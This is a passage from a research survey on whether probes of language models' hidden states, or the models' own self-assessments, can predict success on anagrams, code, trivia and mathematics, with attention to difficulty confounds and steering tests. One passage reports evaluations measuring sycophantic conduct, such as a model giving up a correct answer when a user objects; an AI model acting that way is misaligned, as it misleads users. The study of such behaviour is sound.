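Neither Bhattacharyya and colleagues nor Kazemi and colleagues examined hidden states, so their results don't show whether a model has a correctness signal before it attempts an anagram. An experiment could test this with pairs of letter sets, matched for length and letter frequency, in which only one set forms a word.

Such pairs take some care to build. Replacing the g in "garden" with c, h, p or w gives the letters of "dancer", "harden", "pander" and "wander", while replacing it with v gives letters that spell no common English word. But v is rarer than g, so a probe could succeed by detecting unusual letters unless other pairs put the rarer letter in the solvable set. The word list also matters even more than usual, because if it omits a word, as the public sample described earlier omits "glean", a solvable set counts as unsolvable.

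The model would receive each set in scrambled order and could answer with a word or "none". The researcher would train a pre-generation probe on these prompts. In a separate run, the researcher would ask the model to estimate, before trying, how likely it is to find a word. Using a separate run keeps this question from changing the state that the probe reads.

One test compares the solvable and unsolvable letter sets in each pair and scores the probe by how often it ranks the solvable set higher. Guessing would score 50% on average. With 400 test pairs, the standard deviation from chance is 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 55% would be two standard deviations above guessing. A high score would mean that, before the model writes anything, its hidden state distinguishes letters that form a word from letters that don't. That is information about the letters rather than the model's own ability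 to solve them, and a different model reading the same prompt might represent it just as well.

A second comparison, between solvable sets that the model solves and ones that it fails, is more directly about the model. The researcher would also have to match these solutions for rarity. The closest match uses two scrambles of the same letters, such as "rokc" and "kcro", which have the same solutions. If the model solves only one, a probe that tells them apart cannot be relying on the length or rarity of the target word. It might still be detecting which scramble looks more like "rock", so the researcher would have to control for the number of letters already in place.

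Repeated attempts at the same string need a different method. The hidden state before the answer depends only on the prompt, so it is the same whether the next attempt succeeds or fails. A pre-generation probe can therefore at best predict the model's success rate on that string. To tell good attempts from bad ones, a probe has to read states from after the model starts writing. Kirin probed states early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer. Once the prediction included question difficulty, the hidden states added little across different questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. An anagram experiment should therefore report results both across different strings and across attempts at the same string.

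The same tests would apply to the model's stated confidence. If the probe separated solved from unsolved anagrams and the stated confidence did not, the model would contain a signal that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. If both separated solvable from unsolvable sets of letters but neither predicted which solvable ones the model gets right, they would reflect whether a solution exists rather than the model's chance of finding it.

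Sorting needs a different contrast, because every list has a correct order. The researcher could keep the words the same and change only which letters move. With Gemini's seventeen words, moving j and q to the end of the alphabet would leave the English order correct, but moving s and i would make it wrong. A model that falls back on English order would get the first version right and the second wrong. If its confidence or a probe's reading differed between the two, the difference could be a sign of the coming failure or a reaction to the letters named in the prompt. To separate these explanations, the researcher would have to use each pair of letters both in lists where moving them changes the correct order and in lists where it doesn't.

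## Code graded by unit tests and the prediction of failure before the first token

No one seems to have run the anagram experiment just described, but several groups have trained pre-generation probes on programming, mathematics and trivia. These probes often predict whether the model will succeed, but a probe that works on one kind of task may do no better than guessing on another.

### Unit tests as checkers

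Programming is harder than sorting words or adding numbers, but it can also be checked automatically. The model has to write a procedure that works for every valid input. Many different programs can meet that requirement, so a checker runs the program instead of comparing it with an answer key. A unit test supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected one. The program usually counts as correct only if it passes every test.

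Tests can miss errors. Suppose a model writes a program to find the largest number in a list, and the program starts from 0 and keeps any larger number it meets. It correctly returns 7 for the list 3, 7, 2, but it returns 0 instead of −1 for the list −3, −1. Tests without negative numbers would miss this error. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) gives incomplete test suites as one reason to look for signs of failure inside the model.

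The gap between passing ordinary tests and being correct can be large. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, used tasks that come with both ordinary tests and a test for a security weakness. DeepSeek-Coder 33B passed the ordinary tests on 82.7% of the Python tasks, but passed both kinds on only 38.7%. A probe trained on ordinary test results therefore predicts whether a program will pass those tests, which doesn't establish that the program is correct.

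### One hidden state before the program

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) probed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers. The model attempted 444 competition-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench, ranging from easy to hard. Its first program passed the tests on 40.1% of them.

The probe's input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, a vector of 2,560 numbers. That is far more than the number of tasks, so a probe could easily overfit. Di Cicco therefore reduced the vectors' dimensions, keeping 95% of their variance, before fitting a logistic regression. In each of 50 random splits, he chose the layer and the other settings using 80% of the tasks and tested the probe on the rest. The average AUROC was 0.881.

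Prompt length offers a shortcut, since length alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove it, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each number hⱼ in the hidden state, using the prompt's length in tokens, n, and kept only the remainder:

rⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼn)

If aⱼ is 2 and bⱼ is 0.01, the line predicts a value of 5 for a 300-token prompt, so an actual value of 5.4 leaves a remainder of 0.4. A probe trained on these remainders still reached 0.842. The subtraction removes only linear effects of length, but three more flexible models given only the length reached at most 0.657. Length therefore explains little of the probe's success.

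The wording of the problem might explain more than its length does. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) also used LiveCodeBench in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, and their classifier trained only on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for three of their models. Those were different models, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed, so the figures don't transfer directly to Di Cicco's model. They suggest, though, that prompt length is a weak baseline. Di Cicco did not test a wording baseline, so the probe may largely be recognising hard problems.

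Some programs may also have been labeled as failures only because they ran out of room. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, and Di Cicco does not report how many programs were cut off. Kirin's experience with GSM8K shows that, under a tight limit, a probe trained to predict correctness can end up predicting long answers instead.

#### Other code and altered prompts

Di Cicco studied one model and did not test the probe on other tasks. Klassert tested transfer with decision-tree probes on four open-weight models. These probes used states from the response itself, but much of the signal was already present at the start. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the AUROC was 0.863 at the first token and 0.903 at the last token of the code.

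The other benchmark, BigCodeBench, requires programs that call software libraries. The table gives the range across the four models, using the best token positions for each.

| Probe trained on | Tested on LiveCodeBench | Tested on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.86–0.90 | 0.58–0.65 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.73–0.82 | 0.64–0.73 |

Success on BigCodeBench is hard to predict even for probes trained on it, so poor transfer only partly explains the low scores in that column. Probes trained on BigCodeBench did better on LiveCodeBench than on BigCodeBench itself.

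Sternfeld and colleagues made small random changes to each task's prompt, some of only one letter, and trained a separate probe for each task to predict which versions would lead to working, secure code. Because every version poses the same task, a probe can't succeed by recognising a hard one. The average AUROC was about 0.70. But the probes may have learned which words matter, because the researchers altered each token in 18 ways, and a random split puts changes to the same token in both the training and the test data.

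Forecasts were better when security required an added check, such as validating a user's input (0.753), than when it depended on a single setting, such as the choice of encryption algorithm (0.674). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model determines the program's overall structure before it starts writing, but selects such settings only when it reaches them. If so, the prompt's hidden state contains no sign of some failures because the choices that cause them come later.

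### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a forecast learned from trivia questions works elsewhere. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and an especially simple probe. It takes the average hidden state before right answers, μ₁, and the average before wrong answers, μ₀, and uses the difference between them as a direction:

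w = μ₁ − μ₀

score = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

Here m is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. In a two-dimensional example, if the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A hidden state of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it slightly on the side of right answers. Its second coordinate has no effect because the two averages have the same second coordinate.

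The researchers learned this direction from TriviaQA, a large dataset of general-knowledge questions, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same outcomes using only a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of each question. The table shows the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Direction from TriviaQA | Question text only |
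|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, a more flexible text-only classifier, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.90, beat the hidden-state direction for every model. But the text-only forecasts transferred poorly, while the direction kept much of its accuracy on other factual questions.

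The direction's success on arithmetic is surprising because it was learned from trivia, but it may mainly separate additions from multiplications. The arithmetic set mixes additions with much harder multiplications, and the prompt's examples include both 927 + 855 and 531 × 955. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't report results for each operation.

The direction learned from TriviaQA was close to useless on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions, but the result for simple arithmetic doesn't fit this explanation well. The direction failed to transfer to word problems with several steps, and the test conditions were unusual, because the prompt's examples gave only final answers and the models solved just 11% to 44% of the problems. Some signal was still present, since directions learned from GSM8K itself classified 65% to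 67% of its questions correctly, compared with 50% for the TriviaQA direction.

#### "I don't know" answers

Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", although the prompt asked for a definite answer. The questions that drew this reply scored lowest, below those that the model answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore interpret the direction as a measure of confidence. High scores also fit this reading. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring errors put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late.

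The probe may partly detect a coming refusal, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they learned the direction. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, separated right answers, wrong answers and refusals on three sets of factual questions. When he dropped the refusals from the test, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 83% of its advantage over text-only baselines. Its forecasts also transferred well between the three sets, but transfer collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. So even among factual questions, the forecasts generalize for some models but not others.

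### Success rates in mathematics and code

Because outcomes can vary between attempts, Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem and used the share of correct ones as its success rate. One of their datasets, drawn from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), also scores each problem's difficulty for people by how well students did.

They trained linear probes to predict both quantities from hidden states at the end of the prompt. The first two rows below give rank correlations, where 1 means the probe orders the problems perfectly and 0 means no relation. The other rows give the AUROC for predicting whether the majority of five answers is right. All figures are for GPT-OSS-20B, which has three levels of reasoning.

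| Prediction | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, AMC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model's success rate, AMC | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Majority vote, AMC | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Majority vote, MATH | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Majority vote, GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Majority vote, AIME 2025 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The hidden states reflect what students find hard more clearly than what the model itself finds hard. The two kinds of difficulty also diverged as reasoning increased, with the correlation between the probe's forecast of the model's success and the students' difficulty scores weakening from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every level of reasoning, the forecast still predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did, so it contains information beyond what students find hard.

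Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. Some of this effect may arise because they sampled only five answers per problem from GPT-OSS-20B. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all five answers will be right in 59% of such samples (0.9⁵), and the problem will then look identical to one the model always solves. With longer reasoning, more problems have success rates this high.

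Their headline result, a fall in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, is an average that also includes MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and with high reasoning the model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC of 0.38 there depends on how the probe ranked two failures. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, AUROC did not fall.

#### How the sampling method changes the target

What counts as success depends on how one uses the model. If a model answers a problem correctly in 40% of its attempts, a single attempt will usually fail, but at least one of five independent attempts will be right with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A probe trained to predict whether a single attempt will succeed is therefore predicting a different event from one trained to predict whether any of five will.

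The effect on the forecasts varies between models. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 when the model always chose the most probable next token and 0.76 with a majority vote over five sampled answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the corresponding figures were 0.79 and 0.80.

On LiveCodeBench, where a model succeeded if at least one of its five programs passed, forecasts were much better for weak models. The AUROC was 0.90 to 0.91 for two Qwen2.5-Coder models that solved about 15% of the tasks, but only 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved 77% to 79%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, word frequencies alone predicted success at least as well as the linear probe. None of these studies examined the hidden states of current frontier models, and the results give little reason to expect good forecasts for them.

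#### Transfer within mathematics

Probes trained on MATH reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for six of seven models, nearly as good as probes trained on GSM8K. For the seventh, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they scored 0.52. Probes can therefore predict success on word problems in advance for many models, at least when the probe was trained on mathematics and the model can write out its reasoning. Probes trained on GSM8K transferred less reliably to MATH, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.80. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to code.

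Even imperfect forecasts can save money. The researchers built a program that sends each problem to the model with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the forecast probability of success, c is the model's cost and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of the best single model at about 70% lower cost. As with the addition detectors, an outside program uses the forecast, not the model itself.

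### Does changing the forecast change the solution?

Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, tested this by changing the hidden state. They first trained probes to predict whether Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B would solve mathematical problems. To rule out shortcuts, they balanced the topics and matched 423 solved problems with 423 unsolved ones of similar length, both averaging 83 tokens. The probes were right 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and flexible probes did no better than linear ones. A linear probe's accuracy rose as the model read the prompt, from 54% a tenth of the way through to 65% halfway and 74% at the end.

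The researchers call this signal a "solvability belief", meaning only a state that predicts success. They then added a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state at the end of the prompt and had the model solve the problem.

| Problems | Probe's forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, forecast raised | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4% → 8.4% |
| Coding, forecast raised | 0.08 → 0.96 | 10.9% → 10.8% |
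| Hard mathematics, forecast lowered | 0.94 → 0.05 | 91.3% → 91.2% |
| Coding, forecast lowered | 0.95 → 0.06 | 93.1% → 93.0% |

Logic puzzles and planning tasks gave the same result. Reversing the forecast neither helped the models nor hurt them.

Adding enough of a probe's direction to a hidden state always changes the probe's reading, so the forecast's reversal to 0.97 doesn't show that the model now treated the problem as solvable. Dai and Fan's edits to the count also changed the probe's reading but rarely changed the answer, though broader edits sometimes did.

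Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. Representing a problem as easy would not give a model the ability to solve it, but might lead the model to write less reasoning, check less or state higher confidence. Sanyal and colleagues report none of these. Their experiment is evidence of a gap between assessing a problem and being able to solve it, but leaves open whether the assessment affects anything else.

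They explain the gap by geometry. Their measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states effectively occupies:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Equal variance in 20 directions gives a ratio of 20. It was 34 to 44 for states before the answer and 16 to 18 for states during the reasoning. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a small push in the larger space can't redirect a process confined to the smaller one. But a difference in dimension doesn't rule out influence. The final hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and it still determines a single next token.

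In Kazei's experiments on refusals, pushing Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state along one direction before the first token made most of the answers that would have been wrong begin like refusals, although only about a third continued as refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden state worked equally well. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the originally correct answers intact. In this experiment, the direction affected whether the model attempted an answer but not whether it knew one.

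## Whether the signal is about the model or about the problem

Models fail hard problems more often than easy ones, and a hidden state computed from a question normally reflects its difficulty. A probe that detects only difficulty can therefore predict many failures, even if the model represents nothing about itself. Kirin compares such a probe to a teacher who expects a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and is often right without watching the student. This objection applies to the pre-generation probes for code, trivia and mathematics, and to the detector for addition errors.

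### How difficulty alone produces a high AUROC

Pooling easy and hard items raises AUROC within a single task just as it does across tasks. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 sums of three-digit numbers and 20 of 100 sums of twelve-digit numbers. A score based only on length ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 7,600 of the 9,775 right-wrong pairs and ties 2,075, for an AUROC of 0.88. Among sums of one length, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

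Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula for questions that a model attempts several times:

AUROC(all) = λ × AUROC(within questions) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between questions)

Here λ is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which both answers are to the same question. Any score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of 0.5 on those pairs. In the standard design, the model answers each question once, so λ is zero, and even a high AUROC can't show that a probe detects how a particular attempt is going.

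Bulut also measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by whether R1's other solutions to the same problem were right, and for 92% of the problems there was only one other. This score reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes of reasoning. Because the score is based on R1's own results, it does not separate what is hard for every model from what is hard for R1 in particular.

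Features less obvious than length can also indicate a question's difficulty. Kazei describes question sets in which the easy questions are about events before the end of a model's training and the hard ones are about later events. A probe could predict errors on such a set by detecting the year 2025. Kazei therefore accepts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats a classifier given the question's year, topic, length and keywords.

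Several controls address the objection, and they don't all remove the same thing.

| Comparison | What it rules out as an explanation |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | Everything about the question, including how often this model solves it |
| Probes on another model's hidden states | Whatever another model also represents about the question |
| Classifiers given the text and output probabilities | Whatever an observer can find without hidden states |

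### Two answers to the same question

Bulut applied the first control to 128 problems from the MATH dataset, using 256 solutions to each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A linear probe on the hidden states four tokens into the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, close to the 0.84 of an earlier study with a similar design. Bulut then ran the same probe on the 22 problems that had enough of both right and wrong solutions, comparing only solutions to the same problem. The AUROC fell to 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed near 0.5 at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

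A probe trained across problems may learn how hard each problem is and miss a weaker signal of how the attempt is going. To test this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on the remainder. It scored 0.490 at four tokens and 0.556 at 32. Probes fitted to individual problems detected a strong signal in three of the 22 problems, but those three accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

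Kirin's results on a logic task are more favourable. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Given a few facts and rules, it has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe reads the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that had stated a conclusion by then.

On a first set of questions, the probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline six facts about each, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof.

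| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states add 0.053 to the stronger baseline, but the interval (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero. Yet when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%).

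A later check suggests that the probe mainly detects when the model is about to rush to a wrong conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first in 78% of cases. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The short failures in Bulut's data look similar. Such haste is a property of the attempt rather than of the question's difficulty. But it can be detected from the text alone, since a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. On GSM8K and on a second version of Ouro, the probe ranked 53% and 57% of pairs correctly, and neither result was clearly better than guessing.

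Probes that read finished solutions have more information. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report that their probe reaches an AUROC of 0.953 across problems for Qwen2.5-3B. They also had four models solve 50 problems five times each and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The scores differed by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a difference of d standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC within problems would then be 0.54 to 0.69 across the four models, and 0.65 for Qwen2.5-3B. Only 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, so its 0.65 is a rough estimate, but it is far below 0.953.

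Even a probe that succeeds within questions may be detecting the model's judgement of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, took one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model, in a separate prompt, whether each was correct. Most of the model's verdicts were accurate, so Lu focused on confident verdicts that were wrong. Directions learned from correctness labels usually ranked wrong answers that the model had judged correct above right answers that it had judged incorrect. In all four models tested, a direction for the model's verdict transferred between mathematics and film trivia, but a direction for actual correctness did not.

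This is evidence that the signal is about the model, in the sense that it follows the model's own assessment. But another model might assess the same answers the same way, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model has information an outsider lacks.

### Another model reads the same question

Philosophers call a person's special knowledge of their own mind privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without observing their own behaviour. A language model would have privileged access if it had information about itself that an outsider, such as another model reading the same question, could not get.

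Predicting a weakness specific to one model doesn't always require privileged access to that model's hidden states. For example, a probe on Llama's hidden states could be trained on Qwen 2.5-32B's results to predict Qwen's failures on eleven-item lists, if Llama's states reflect the length of the list.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind to predict whether each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, would answer a question correctly. They compared probes that used the model's own hidden state at the end of the question with probes that used the other models' states or the output of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors without answering it. Three datasets tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics. On the full datasets, a model's own states gave little or no advantage over the other sources.

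Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models hid the advantage of using a model's own states to predict its success. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics. Suppose Llama and Qwen agree on 800 of 1,000 questions, and a probe on Llama's states predicts perfectly whether Llama will succeed but has no separate information about Qwen. It will still predict Qwen's result correctly on those 800 questions and be wrong on the other 200.

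The researchers therefore tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because the two models' results there are opposites, and a probe on Llama's states could learn to predict the other model's success by predicting Llama's and reversing it.

The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the model's own states minus that of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers. The results come from a version of the experiment that adds the larger Qwen3 32B.

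| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On factual questions where the models disagree, each model's own states have a small advantage. This advantage is close to zero in early layers and grows with depth, which is consistent with the model retrieving a fact from memory as the computation proceeds. Models differ in which facts they have memorised, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies largely in its structure, which is available to any model.

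Testing on disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, since anything it has learned about the other model's success pushes it toward the wrong prediction. The gap is therefore better evidence that model-specific information exists than of how useful that information is.

A stricter comparison would use a nearly identical model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out that a model always resembles itself more than any other model, so it may predict itself best without any special access. They asked 21 models to judge sentences and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. Once they accounted for similarity, being the same model made no further difference. Ashuach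 and colleagues did not include a near-copy of any model. A second Llama trained on the same data from a different random start might have memorised much the same facts, and its states might predict the first one's errors equally well.

They also did not test counting, anagrams or code. These tasks rarely depend on an obscure fact, so the result for mathematics is probably the better guide to them.

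### What the text and the output probabilities already reveal

An outsider can also read the model's answer and, for many models, the probabilities of its tokens. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measures how much hidden states add to this information. Its baseline combines the prompt, the answer, the answer's length and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated answers. The paper tests this baseline on two cybersecurity tasks: recalling the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and answering multiple-choice questions. All figures are AUROCs for detecting errors.

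| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

Used alone, the hidden states score highest on the recall task, but they also add least to the baseline there. An error on this task means that the model has invented a catalogue number, and for Qwen the number itself gives an AUROC of 0.983, which leaves little room for improvement. On both tasks, adding hidden states closes a similar share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score (14% to 17% in all four rows), so the small gains on recall don't mean that the states hold less extra information there.

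A weak baseline can make hidden states look much more informative than they are. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.787 for a probe that reads Qwen2.5-3B's hidden state after the first step of reasoning, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that uses word frequencies in the same step. They interpret the gap as evidence that the model is aware of errors that don't show in its text. But the hidden state also depends on the problem, which the classifier doesn't see, so part of the gap could reflect the problem's difficulty. Yuan and colleagues' comparison within problems, which holds difficulty fixed, used complete solutions rather than first steps.

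#### Changing the signal

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether changing the signal changes the outcome. While the model was reasoning, they altered its hidden state along the probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Setting α = 1 removes the component that the probe reads, and setting α = 8 reverses it and makes it seven times its original size. Accuracy barely moved at α = 1, rising from 53% to 55% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 60% to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. At α = 8, accuracy fell to 47% for the 3B model and rose to 64% for the 7B model.

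In another test, the researchers mixed hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal mixture made Qwen2.5-3B's output incoherent, and its accuracy fell from 65% to zero. This is weak evidence about the error signal, since the inserted states also encode the wording of a different solution. When the researchers subtracted only half of the probe's component, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy stayed at 65%, while the larger model's went from 33% to 47%. All the larger model's results in this test are multiples of one fifteenth, so the rise may amount to two problems out of 15.

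Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. Their results rule out a large, dependable gain in accuracy from these edits. But as in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, accuracy alone can't show whether the signal affects anything else.

### Asking the models about themselves

Difficulty can also explain a model's statements about how likely it is to succeed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can become more reliable in practice, without any self-knowledge, by giving lower confidence to questions that look hard.

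Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code. They then compared the models in pairs to test whether a model that said yes to a question did better on it than one that said no. The average rank correlation, where zero means no relation, was 0.037 on a general-knowledge set and 0.072 on MATH.

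Even these small correlations don't require knowledge of particular weaknesses. Suppose a strong model solves easy and medium questions, a weak one solves only easy questions, and each correctly predicts which questions it can solve. Their predictions differ on the medium questions, and so do their results. To make these predictions, each model needs only a general sense of difficulty and a rough estimate of its own overall ability. This effect disappears between models of equal accuracy, and when Moran and Whiting compared only such pairs, the correlation vanished on every benchmark except MATH.

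The exception came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. The resulting estimate still informs a user, but producing it takes roughly as much computation as answering the problem.

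In six of seven cases, the average yes-or-no answer of all the models predicted a model's results better than the model's own assessments, averaged over 20 repetitions. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group's average and 0.622 for the model's own assessments.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much the same for behaviour more broadly. They tested twelve model configurations on nine evaluations, most of which concern conduct, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The models predicted how often they would behave in a certain way under various conditions, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

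| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, given the same questions | +0.35 |

With the exact questions, a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than other models' behaviour. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge.

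The evaluation closest to checkable tasks, which measures accuracy in different academic subjects, is the least able to reveal self-knowledge. Which subjects are hard varies so little between models that only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to one model. A model with perfect self-knowledge would therefore look almost the same on this evaluation as one that knew only which subjects are generally hard.

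Some reports that look like introspection are also no more accurate than another model's guesses. *In-Context Neurofeedback* discusses work by Comsa and Shanahan in which a model correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. A different model could infer the temperature just as well from the prompt and the output. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the first model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was.

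Studies disagree on whether a model can be trained to predict its own behaviour better than another model can. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using predictions of how a change to the prompt would affect the answer, and found that the second model did as well as the first.

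### Evidence for a model-specific part

Some results depend on more than how hard a problem is in general. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' study of competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states predicted its failures better than student scores did, and its success rate better than the wording of the problems did. With little reasoning, the rank correlation with success rate was 0.58 for the hidden states, 0.42 for word frequencies and 0.30 for problem length. With much reasoning, the figures fell to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.19. The hidden states therefore contain some information about which problems are hard for this model in particular, though Ashuach and colleagues' null result in mathematics suggests that another model's hidden states might reveal it too.

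The most recent evidence concerns kinds of task rather than single questions. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 27 open and six proprietary models on visual tasks such as counting objects and reading text in images. Before attempting any test questions, the models predicted their accuracy on each kind of task. GLM-4.6V-Flash predicted 80% on spatial relations and 82% on visual mathematics, but scored 88% and 52%. Across the open models, the harder of two kinds could be identified from a model's own predictions only 52% of the time, but from the other models' average accuracy 94% of the time.

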